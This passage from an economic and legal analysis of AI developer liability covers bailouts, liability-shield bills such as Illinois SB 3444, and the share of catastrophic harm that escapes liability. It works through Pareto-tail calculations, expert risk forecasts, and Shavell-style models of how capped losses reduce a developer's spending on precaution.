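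In a letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that Washington would have no choice but to rescue it. The letter offers little evidence of intent. But even unintended entanglement could put pressure on the government to rescue a developer, and developers have since promised hundreds of billions of dollars to computing suppliers.

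Even if a government can't do without a developer's models, it may not need to protect the developer's shareholders, because the business could keep running in bankruptcy. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes further and proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. Hospitals and banks could then keep using the models. If the government paid shareholders little or nothing, a takeover would leave the developer's incentive to avoid a catastrophe almost intact.

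### Bills to limit liability for catastrophes

A developer would not need a rescue if the law had already excused it from paying. In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, which would have excused developers from paying for "critical harms". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that these were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

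To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also meet the publication requirement by accepting the European Union's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).

The bill would have removed liability for the most serious accidents. A developer that was careless but not reckless could have owed $900 million for $900 million of property damage, but nothing for $1.1 billion of damage. Anthropic can pay up to about $250 billion, so the bill would have excused it from paying for a wide range of harms that it could afford. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have gained less, because it already owes nothing under negligence law.

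OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Munis reports that Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thought the bill set a very low bar for developers, and that Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI then changed its position. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the liability shield and had testified for the bill because of its other provisions.

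The full Senate never voted on the bill, which went back on May 22 to the committee that assigns bills (BillTrack50, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. The law, which the governor signed in July, requires safety frameworks and outside audits from the largest developers (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

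In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* explains that the proposal would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but would not give developers full immunity and left the exact limits unclear. The proposal was narrower than the Illinois bill in that respect, but it could still matter a great deal, because a criminal or terrorist using a model is one of the most likely ways for a catastrophe to begin.

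Later federal drafts had different aims. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give liability protection to the independent organizations that audit developers, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A September Senate draft would override state AI laws but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

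House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360) reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers. President Trump could veto such bills, but a new federal cap on liability now looks less likely than it did in March.

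### Public anger and public debt

A catastrophe could make voters so angry that no politician would want to help the company responsible. Trout notes that the more one expects a disaster to bring harsh new regulation, the less one should expect it to bring a bailout. A government can still do both, as when it rescued banks in 2008 and then put them under much stricter rules.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 is probably the best American example of a disaster with an obvious culprit. Trout looked at it briefly and found that the government gave the oil company BP little free help. BP relied on public emergency services at first, but the government largely recovered the cost. Federal law capped an oil company's liability for economic damage at $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. Under intense political pressure, BP waived the cap, and the disaster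 eventually cost it about $65 billion. An AI developer with a cap on its liability might face similar pressure to pay more.

But BP could afford to pay. Public anger could not make a developer that was already bankrupt pay its victims any more, so the government would have to pay the rest.

The US government can borrow a lot in an emergency. It spent roughly $5 trillion on its response to COVID-19, so it could probably cover the $750 billion in the example above. A million deaths would be harder to cover. At the Transportation Department's value, they would cost $14.2 trillion, almost half of a year's GDP. Federal debt held by the public also rose from 79% of GDP in 2019 to about 100% in 2025. After a catastrophe, the government would be borrowing while its tax revenue fell, and lenders might demand higher interest. Smaller countries would reach their borrowing limits much sooner. The US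 government might not pay foreigners at all, and more than two-thirds of the average loss in the Lloyd's scenario falls outside the United States.

Governments don't necessarily pay even when they can borrow. The families of Americans who died of COVID-19 received nothing comparable to the September 11 awards. The main federal payment specifically for COVID-19 deaths was up to $9,000 toward each funeral.

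A shortage of public money makes the government less likely to compensate victims, but it could still help the developer. Congress could limit the developer's liability after the event, as it did for the airlines in 2001. Unless Congress also created a fund for victims, this would cost the Treasury nothing, because the victims would bear the loss.

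## How much of the expected harm escapes liability?

A developer that causes $1 trillion of harm and can pay $250 billion leaves three-quarters of the damage unpaid. Before anything goes wrong, though, the developer faces many possible accidents, some of which it could easily pay for. The uncollectable share averages over all of them:

1 − E[min(D, W)] / E[D].

E means the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability, so E[D] is the expected harm and E[min(D, W)] is what the developer expects to pay. The calculations below use social cost for D and assume that a court holds the developer liable for all of it. Courts often award less, so more harm would escape liability in practice.

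### An example with three accidents

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion, and a 0.05% chance of causing $16 trillion, roughly what COVID-19 cost the United States. These illustrative probabilities give an expected harm of $10.1 billion a year.

| Damages | Yearly probability | Expected harm | Expected payment if W is $250 billion | Expected payment if W is $1.5 trillion |
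|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2,000 million | $500 million | $2,000 million |
| $16 trillion | 0.05% | $8,000 million | $125 million | $750 million |
| Total | | $10,100 million | $725 million | $2,850 million |
| Uncollectable share | | | 93% | 72% |

The $250 billion is roughly Anthropic's cash after its IPO, and the $1.5 trillion is its market value at the IPO price. Shareholders could lose that full market value, but victims could collect less. Even measured against the $1.5 trillion, 72% of the expected harm falls on people other than shareholders.

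The share of expected harm that escapes liability would be larger if a government rescue were likely. With a 50% chance of a complete rescue after either of the two bigger accidents, the developer would expect to pay about $413 million a year, and the share would rise from 93% to 96%.

Counting everyday harms lowers the uncollectable share of expected harm but doesn't help the victims of a catastrophe. If the same developer also causes $1 billion a year of routine harm, such as copyright violations, and pays for all of it, the uncollectable share falls from 93% to 84%, but $9.4 billion a year still escapes liability. The dollar amount is therefore useful as well as the percentage.

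### Changing the probabilities

Many people would say these probabilities are too high. If all three were ten times lower, expected harm would fall to about $1 billion a year, and the amount escaping liability would also fall tenfold. The share of expected harm escaping liability would still be 93%, because expected harm and expected payment would shrink by the same factor.

The result is different if only the $16 trillion accident becomes less likely.

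| Change to the example | Expected harm per year | Escapes if W is $250 billion | Escapes if W is $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.1 billion | 93% ($9.4 billion) | 72% ($7.3 billion) |
| All probabilities ten times lower | $1.0 billion | 93% ($0.9 billion) | 72% ($0.7 billion) |
| Only the $16 trillion accident ten times less likely | $2.9 billion | 79% ($2.3 billion) | 25% ($0.7 billion) |
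| Only the $16 trillion accident ten times more likely | $82.1 billion | 98% ($80.3 billion) | 88% ($72.5 billion) |

The uncollectable share of expected harm depends on how likely enormous accidents are compared with large ones, not on the overall level of risk. If every accident were ten times less likely than the example assumes, expected harm would be ten times lower, but the uncollectable share would be the same. The share would be smaller if only the trillion-dollar accidents were less likely than assumed.

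The same reasoning applies to forecasts, which usually cover the whole AI industry. If five similar developers contributed equally to the risk, each one's probability of causing harm of any given size would be a fifth of the industry's, and the uncollectable share of each one's expected harm would be the same as if a single developer posed all the risk.

### Heavy tails

Statisticians often use the Pareto distribution to describe a range of losses with a heavy tail. It has two parameters, the smallest loss, m, and the tail exponent, a. The chance that an accident costs more than x is (m/x)^a. Accidents above $100 billion are a tenth as common as accidents above $10 billion if the exponent is 1, and a hundredth as common if it is 2, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

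When a is above 1, the average loss is a × m / (a − 1), and the part of it that lies above W is m^a × W^(1−a) / (a − 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the uncollectable share:

(m/W)^(a−1) / a.

In the table, the smallest loss is $1 billion and W is $250 billion. The last column counts every loss above $16 trillion as $16 trillion.

| Tail exponent | Accidents that exceed $250 billion | Uncollectable share | Share with a $16 trillion ceiling |
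|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 48 | undefined | 74% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 430 | 52% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 4,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 1 in 62,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With an exponent of 1.1, the developer could pay in full for 429 of every 430 accidents, but 52% of the expected harm would still escape liability. Raising W, the amount the developer could pay, to $1.5 trillion would only lower that share to 44%. With an exponent of 2, the judgment-proof problem almost disappears.

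The three-accident example assumes an even heavier tail than any row of the table. Accidents of at least $1 trillion are only five times rarer than accidents of at least $10 billion, though the threshold is 100 times as high, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35. The 93% figure depends on this assumption, so anyone who finds such a heavy tail implausible has reason to doubt that figure too.

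There is little evidence on real exponents, and none of it concerns AI. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and estimated an exponent below 1 for the number of deaths. For data breaches, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated an exponent of about 0.7 in 2010, but they counted stolen records, and a breach with ten times as many records usually costs less than ten times as much. Benjamin Edwards and colleagues later found that a lognormal distribution fitted breaches well. A lognormal distribution's tail eventually becomes thinner than that of any Pareto distribution, which would make the largest losses much rarer.

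Settling the question for AI would take many disasters. If researchers had 25 AI accidents above $1 billion to study and estimated an exponent of 1.3, the margin of error would be about 0.5. The true value could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8, which covers nearly every possibility from a severe problem to a negligible one.

The Pareto formula can also mislead because it has no upper limit on losses. With an exponent of 1.1, about 31% of the expected harm comes from accidents that cost more than the world produces in a year. At an exponent of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite and the formula stops working. Real losses are limited by the number of people and the amount of property that can be harmed. With an exponent of 1.1, a $16 trillion ceiling on losses cuts the share of expected harm that escapes liability from 52% to 27%, so nearly half of the original figure depended on accidents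 worse than COVID-19. The ceiling is a guess, and a deadly global pandemic could exceed it.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Published forecasts can replace some of the invented probabilities. Epidemic forecasts are the easiest to use because the forecasters gave yearly figures for an event of roughly known size. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

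The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, a few months after they answered. The higher figure now applies by the experts' own reasoning, though some might have given the test less weight had they known how soon AI would pass it.

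The difference of 1.2 percentage points is AI's contribution. At the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per death, 100,000 deaths would cost $1.42 trillion, so AI would add at least $17 billion a year to expected harm. If the developer could pay $250 billion, 82% of that added harm would be uncollectable. The true share would be higher, because 100,000 deaths is the minimum for an epidemic to be counted.

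*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the average size as well. It supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion of expected harm. That implies roughly 1.4 million deaths and $12 trillion of harm per epidemic. If W is $250 billion, the developer would expect to pay about $2 billion of the $100 billion, so 98% of the expected harm would escape liability. The share would fall to 87% if W is $1.5 trillion.

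Both estimates depend on AI models helping attackers, and safeguards could prevent much of that. In another of the institute's scenarios, AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI's contribution would then fall from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, reducing the harm that escapes liability by about 90%. The uncollectable share of the harm would stay the same if the remaining epidemics were as large as before.

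### Converting long-term forecasts

Most other forecasts cover decades or a century, while a developer's budget and its ability to pay change from year to year. If P is the probability over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10% chance within a decade comes to 1.05% a year, and a 10% chance within a century to about 0.105%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). The same month Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda's reported figure has no deadline, so it can't be converted to an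 annual chance.

Others have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, again without a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which would be 33% a year.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people contacted. Of these respondents, 655 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 14.4%.

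*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, in 2022. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert said 12% and the median superforecaster 2.13%. Participants had incentives to persuade each other, but four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

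A follow-up in 2023 paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 skeptics. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe included some outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse in population.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the most recent panel, which answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

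| Forecasters | Outcome | Forecast | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Same | 14.4% | 0.16% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.03% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 12% | 0.16% |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
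| Worried group, 2023 | Same | 20% | 0.29% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Same | 10% | 0.14% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | over 10% | over 1% |

Mixing converted and unconverted figures would distort the uncollectable share. Per year, the catastrophe to which the tournament experts gave 12% is only about a ninth as likely as the epidemic to which the biosecurity experts gave 1.5%, but comparing the two percentages directly would make it seem eight times as likely.

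The yearly averages also don't show how the risk changes over time. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, or about 0.001% a year, but their forecasts imply roughly 0.04% a year between 2030 and 2050. The 2026 panel's forecasts for rapid progress imply a falling risk instead, from about 0.2% a year until 2050 to half that afterward. For a developer deciding on precautions now, the superforecasters' average is therefore too high and the panel's is too low.

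### Smaller disasters

The 2026 panel also considered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%, or about 4% and 5% a year. Since the superforecasters gave the higher estimate here, their doubts about AI catastrophes seem to concern the very largest ones. On their view, those catastrophes account for less of the expected harm, so less of it escapes liability.

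Forecasts for engineered pathogens show a similar disagreement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.8% and of extinction at 0.01%, while the biosecurity experts put them at 3% and 1%. The superforecasters therefore considered extinction about 1/80 as likely as a catastrophe, and the experts considered it a third as likely. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction than about catastrophe.

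The uncollectable share is hard to calculate from such forecasts when one category contains very different losses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, or 4.6% a year, if governments and companies took no further measures. With practical safety measures, their five-year estimate fell to 12%.

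"Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something without a price, such as democracy. A developer with $250 billion could pay for a $100 billion loss in full, so none of the harm would escape liability. A million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, and 98% of that would escape liability. The experts' 21% is compatible with either result. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

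### How much weight can the forecasts bear?

AI researchers know the technology, but there is little reason to think they are good at forecasting. In the 2023 survey, people who estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance gave a median of 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome from a loss of control over AI, and their median was 10%, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. In related research, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost a factor of a million depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

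Who takes part may matter too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to participate because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it.

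Individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. AI models' estimates vary much less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 survey's question. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the human researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, so their agreement adds little evidence.

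These weaknesses cast more doubt on the level of risk than on the conclusion that a large share of the expected harm would escape liability. Halving the forecast probabilities of an epidemic would halve the expected harm in dollars but leave the shares that escape at 82% and 98%. The shares would be much lower if the epidemics were smaller. For example, an AI-assisted outbreak that killed 10,000 people would cost $142 billion, and Anthropic could pay all of it.

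### Adding extinction

The outcomes in the table of long-term forecasts would dominate the calculation because they are so much worse than a $16 trillion accident. Killing 10% of humanity would mean about 820 million deaths, valued at $11.6 quadrillion. Even at the superforecasters' average of 0.03% a year, this would add more than $3 trillion a year in expected harm to the $10.1 billion in the three-accident example. The uncollectable share would be above 99.9% whether W was $250 billion or $1.5 trillion.

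Extinction has an even greater effect. With damages of $116 quadrillion, the survey median of 0.05% a year implies an expected harm of about $60 trillion a year, half of world output. Extinction would outweigh the other three accidents combined in expected harm even if its yearly chance were only about 1 in 11.5 million. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation in lives in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million expected lives, which makes even a small contribution to safety look worthwhile.

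Even with Posner's very conservative value of $600 trillion for extinction, the survey median would add about $300 billion a year to expected harm, and 99.7% of the total would escape liability if W were $250 billion.

Some people refuse to let extinction dominate the sum. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated their worry with a story called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no weapon asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a big enough reward gives handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it. Most people think this shows that something is wrong with the reasoning, and some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a certain cutoff.

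It is hard to say where a cutoff should be, and a large risk can look negligible when divided into small enough pieces, such as the risk from one developer on one day. The objection also concerns tiny probabilities, and many AI researchers don't think the probability is tiny. The objection is stronger for someone who accepts the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12% by 2100, or about 1 in 65,000 a year.

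A more practical reason to leave extinction out of a liability calculation is that including it makes the share almost exactly 100% for every developer, from Z.ai to Alphabet, and no realistic increase in W would change that. Without extinction, the calculation can distinguish a developer that could pay for most disasters from one that could pay for hardly any.

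## How much less precaution does a capped loss induce?

In the three-accident example, a developer with $250 billion would expect to pay for about 7% of the harm it risked causing. It might spend much more than 7% of the ideal amount on precaution, because the first safety measures a company takes are often the cheapest and most useful, or it might spend nothing.

### Shavell's model

Shavell studied a firm that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Let x stand for its spending on precaution and p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, but by less with each additional dollar. Society bears both the cost of the precautions and the harm, so the ideal amount of spending is the x that minimizes

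x + p(x) × D.

A firm under strict liability can lose no more than W, so it minimizes

x + p(x) × min(D, W).

For both the firm and society, the best choice is to keep spending on precaution until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. The firm counts a smaller loss than society does, so it stops sooner. Shavell proved that a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all, and that above that level of assets, its care increases with its assets.

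For an AI developer, the right figure for W is debatable. The example below uses both the $250 billion that victims could collect from Anthropic and the $1.5 trillion that its shareholders could lose. The larger figure is probably closer to what the owners have at stake, unless they expect a government rescue.

### A worked example

Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of causing $16 trillion of harm in a year if its developer takes no precautions, and that spending reduces this chance according to

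p(x) = p0 × e^(−x/k).

Here p0 is the initial 1% risk, and k measures how expensive the risk is to reduce. If k is $1 billion, each $1 billion of spending removes 63% of the remaining risk, and halving the risk costs $693 million.

Let L stand for the loss that the decision-maker counts, which is D for society and min(D, W) for the firm. The last dollar of spending pays for itself when (p0 × L / k) × e^(−x/k) = 1, so the best amount to spend is

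x = k × ln(p0 × L / k),

or nothing if p0 × L is less than k. For society, p0 × L is $160 billion. The natural logarithm of 160 is about 5.1, so the ideal spending is $5.1 billion.

| | Ideal | Firm with $1.5 trillion | Firm with $250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending if p0 is 1% | $5.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 250 |
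| Remaining expected harm | $1 billion | $10.7 billion | $64 billion |
| Spending if p0 is 0.1% | $2.8 billion | $0.4 billion | nothing |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

With an initial risk of 1%, the firm with $250 billion spends 18% of the ideal amount but leaves 64 times the ideal level of risk. The firm with $1.5 trillion leaves about 11 times the ideal level. These multiples equal D/W because a firm that spends anything on precaution stops when the remaining risk falls to k/W, and the ideal level is k/D.

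The poorer firm could reach the ideal level of precaution by spending another $4.2 billion, which would reduce expected harm by $63 billion. Anthropic took in $4.2 billion in revenue about every three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. A developer of its size could therefore afford the ideal precautions in this example, but most of the benefit would go to other people.

Someone who doubts that AI is this dangerous might prefer the rows with an initial risk of 0.1%. Lowering every probability by the same factor didn't change the uncollectable share, but it does change how much the firm spends on precautions. A firm with $250 billion spends nothing unless the initial risk is above 0.4%, while society should start spending once the risk is above 1 in 16,000. Between those two levels, the firm has no financial reason to take worthwhile precautions.

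The same method works when accidents vary in size, provided that precautions reduce the probability of each by the same proportion. The firm compares its spending with its average payment, E[min(D, W)]. If it spends anything, the remaining risk equals the ideal risk divided by the collectable share of expected harm. In the three-accident example, 93% of expected harm is uncollectable, so the remaining risk is about 14 times the ideal. When 72% is uncollectable, it is about 3.5 times the ideal.

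### How much does it cost to reduce the risk?

Nobody knows k for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking, and that uncertainty about the harms makes it hard to say how much spending would be appropriate. With the initial risk fixed at 1% and the harm at $16 trillion, changing k gives very different results.

| k | Cost of halving the risk | Ideal spending | Firm with $1.5 trillion | Firm with $250 billion |
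|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $69 million | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $1 billion | $693 million | $5.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $10 billion | $6.9 billion | $27.7 billion | $4.1 billion | nothing |
| $100 billion | $69 billion | $47.0 billion | nothing | nothing |

A firm with limited assets still takes considerable precaution when precaution is cheap, but the capped loss can lead it to take none when precaution is expensive.

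In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) used the same exponential curve for the risk of extinction and had to assume how well spending works. His main case assumes that spending a full year's GDP removes half of the risk that money can remove, and he also tried values from 0% to 99%. For the United States, the main case implies a k of roughly $40 trillion, and even the most favorable value implies more than $6 trillion. Jones still found it worth spending 15.8% of GDP a year in the main case, because so many lives are at stake. With k that high, a firm with $1.5 trillion to lose would spend nothing, however likely the catastrophe was.

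Reducing the risk from a single company's model may cost far less than reducing the risk of extinction for a whole society, so $40 trillion is not a better guide to a developer's k than $1 billion. The two figures differ so much mostly because there are so few measurements.

Jones also allowed for risk that no amount of money can remove, and set it at half of the total in the main case. If half of the 1% risk in the worked example were of this kind, ideal precautions would still leave a risk of about 0.51%, and the firm with $250 billion would leave 0.90%, which is 1.8 times the ideal instead of 64 times. The ratio alone can be misleading, because the firm would still leave $63 billion more expected harm than it should, the same as before.

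The gap also depends on how risk falls with spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled everyday errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and assumed that their frequency falls as a power of the amount of safety training data. At high levels of spending, each extra dollar reduces risk more on such a curve than on an exponential one. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, but a simple curve of this kind, p0 / (1 + x/$1 billion), shows how the example would change. Ideal spending rises to $11.6 billion, while the firm with $250 billion spends $0.6 billion and leaves 8 times as much risk as ideal spending would.

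The 64-fold figure therefore depends on an assumption nobody can check. But on all of these curves, the firm spends less on precaution than it should, and the shortfall grows as D rises above W.

### Does negligence work better?

Under strict liability, extra care only lowers the chance that a firm will have to pay, whereas under negligence a firm that takes due care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Shavell found that this stronger incentive can lead a firm to take ideal care even when its assets are well below the harm it might cause.

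Suppose courts set due care at the ideal $5.1 billion. A firm that ignores the standard chooses the precaution spending that minimizes its own total cost, and it expects to pay another $1 billion in damages. (The expected payment always equals k here, because the firm stops spending when the remaining risk is k/W.) The total is $1.9 billion for the firm with $250 billion and $3.7 billion for the firm with $1.5 trillion. Both firms save money by ignoring the standard, because complying would cost $5.1 billion.

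Compliance becomes the cheaper choice when

W ≥ D/e,

where e is about 2.72. For $16 trillion of harm, the threshold is about $5.9 trillion. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, derived the same threshold from an equivalent example. Neither Microsoft nor Alphabet is worth that much, so neither would reach it even if shareholders lost everything.

A negligence rule works better for somewhat smaller catastrophes. A firm with $1.5 trillion at stake would meet the standard of care for harms of up to $4.1 trillion, which includes the $3.5 trillion average loss in the Lloyd's payment-system scenario. A firm with $250 billion at stake would do so for harms of up to $680 billion. Under strict liability, each firm would take too little care against any harm greater than the amount it has at stake (W).

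Ganuza and Gomez also found that courts can sometimes get firms to take more care by setting a lower standard. The firm with $250 billion would ignore a $5.1 billion standard and spend $0.9 billion, but it would meet a standard set just below $1.9 billion. The remaining risk would fall from 64 times the ideal to about 24 times. A court would have to know how much each developer could lose and set lower standards for the poorer ones, which would be hard to defend to their victims.

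All of these results require courts to know what the right precautions are. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) questions how negligence could govern AI where nobody can identify a fault, and treats liability without proof of fault as a viable alternative. *Operational Agency* (2026), however, argues that safety logs, risk assessments and design choices could show whether a developer behaved as a reasonable expert would. It notes that once radios were available, tugboat operators had a duty to listen to weather warnings, regardless of industry custom.

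Logs could help show that a developer ignored a known danger, but a court couldn't use them to determine whether the right amount to spend was $1 billion or $5 billion, which depends on k, p0 and D. A standard that is too low can be worse than no standard. If courts required only $1 billion of precautions, the firm with $1.5 trillion would spend that amount, whereas strict liability would lead it to spend $2.7 billion. The remaining risk would be about five and a half times as high as under strict liability.

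Causation is another difficulty. The calculation above assumes that a careless firm pays for every accident, but negligence law covers only accidents that proper care would have prevented. If courts could separate these perfectly, a careless firm's expected payment would be

(p(x) − p(x*)) × W,

where x* is the standard of care. This shrinks gradually to zero as spending approaches the standard, so the firm gains no sudden reward for complying. It chooses the same care as under strict liability, and the advantage of negligence disappears. Courts would often be unable to tell which AI accidents better precautions would have prevented, so the actual result would depend on whom they favored when in doubt.

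### Whether to release the system at all

A developer also decides whether to build and release a system. In the worked example, ideal precautions cost $5.1 billion and leave $1 billion of expected harm, so releasing the system is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed $6.1 billion. A developer that could pay all damages would bear the full $6.1 billion under strict liability. Under negligence, it would take due care, owe nothing for the remaining harm, and release the system if it was worth more than $5.1 billion.

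Shavell points out that negligence therefore encourages too much risky activity even among firms with ample assets. The problem is small in this example because precautions remove nearly all of the risk. If precautions could remove only half of the risk, about $81 billion of expected harm would remain after ideal precautions, and a developer that met the standard would ignore all of that harm.

This is a strong argument for strict liability in a field where the best available methods may leave a lot of danger. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability's main advantage is that it directly addresses the central problem of frontier AI, the risk that training and deploying these systems imposes on other people.

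But a capped loss weakens strict liability here too. In the original example, the firm with $250 billion counts a total cost of only $1.9 billion, so it would release a system that it expected to earn $3 billion, even though its precautions and the remaining risk of harm would together cost society about $65 billion. If half of the risk could not be removed, a firm with $1.5 trillion to lose would expect to lose about $8.5 billion from a system that caused $91 billion of expected harm.

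### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

Some precautions limit the damage from an accident without changing its likelihood. On a ship, navigation equipment makes a wreck less likely, while lifeboats only reduce the number of deaths (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003, *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*).

An AI developer's measures to limit the harm from an accident might include a way to shut down every running copy of a model quickly, or a gradual release that limits how many people can use it at first.

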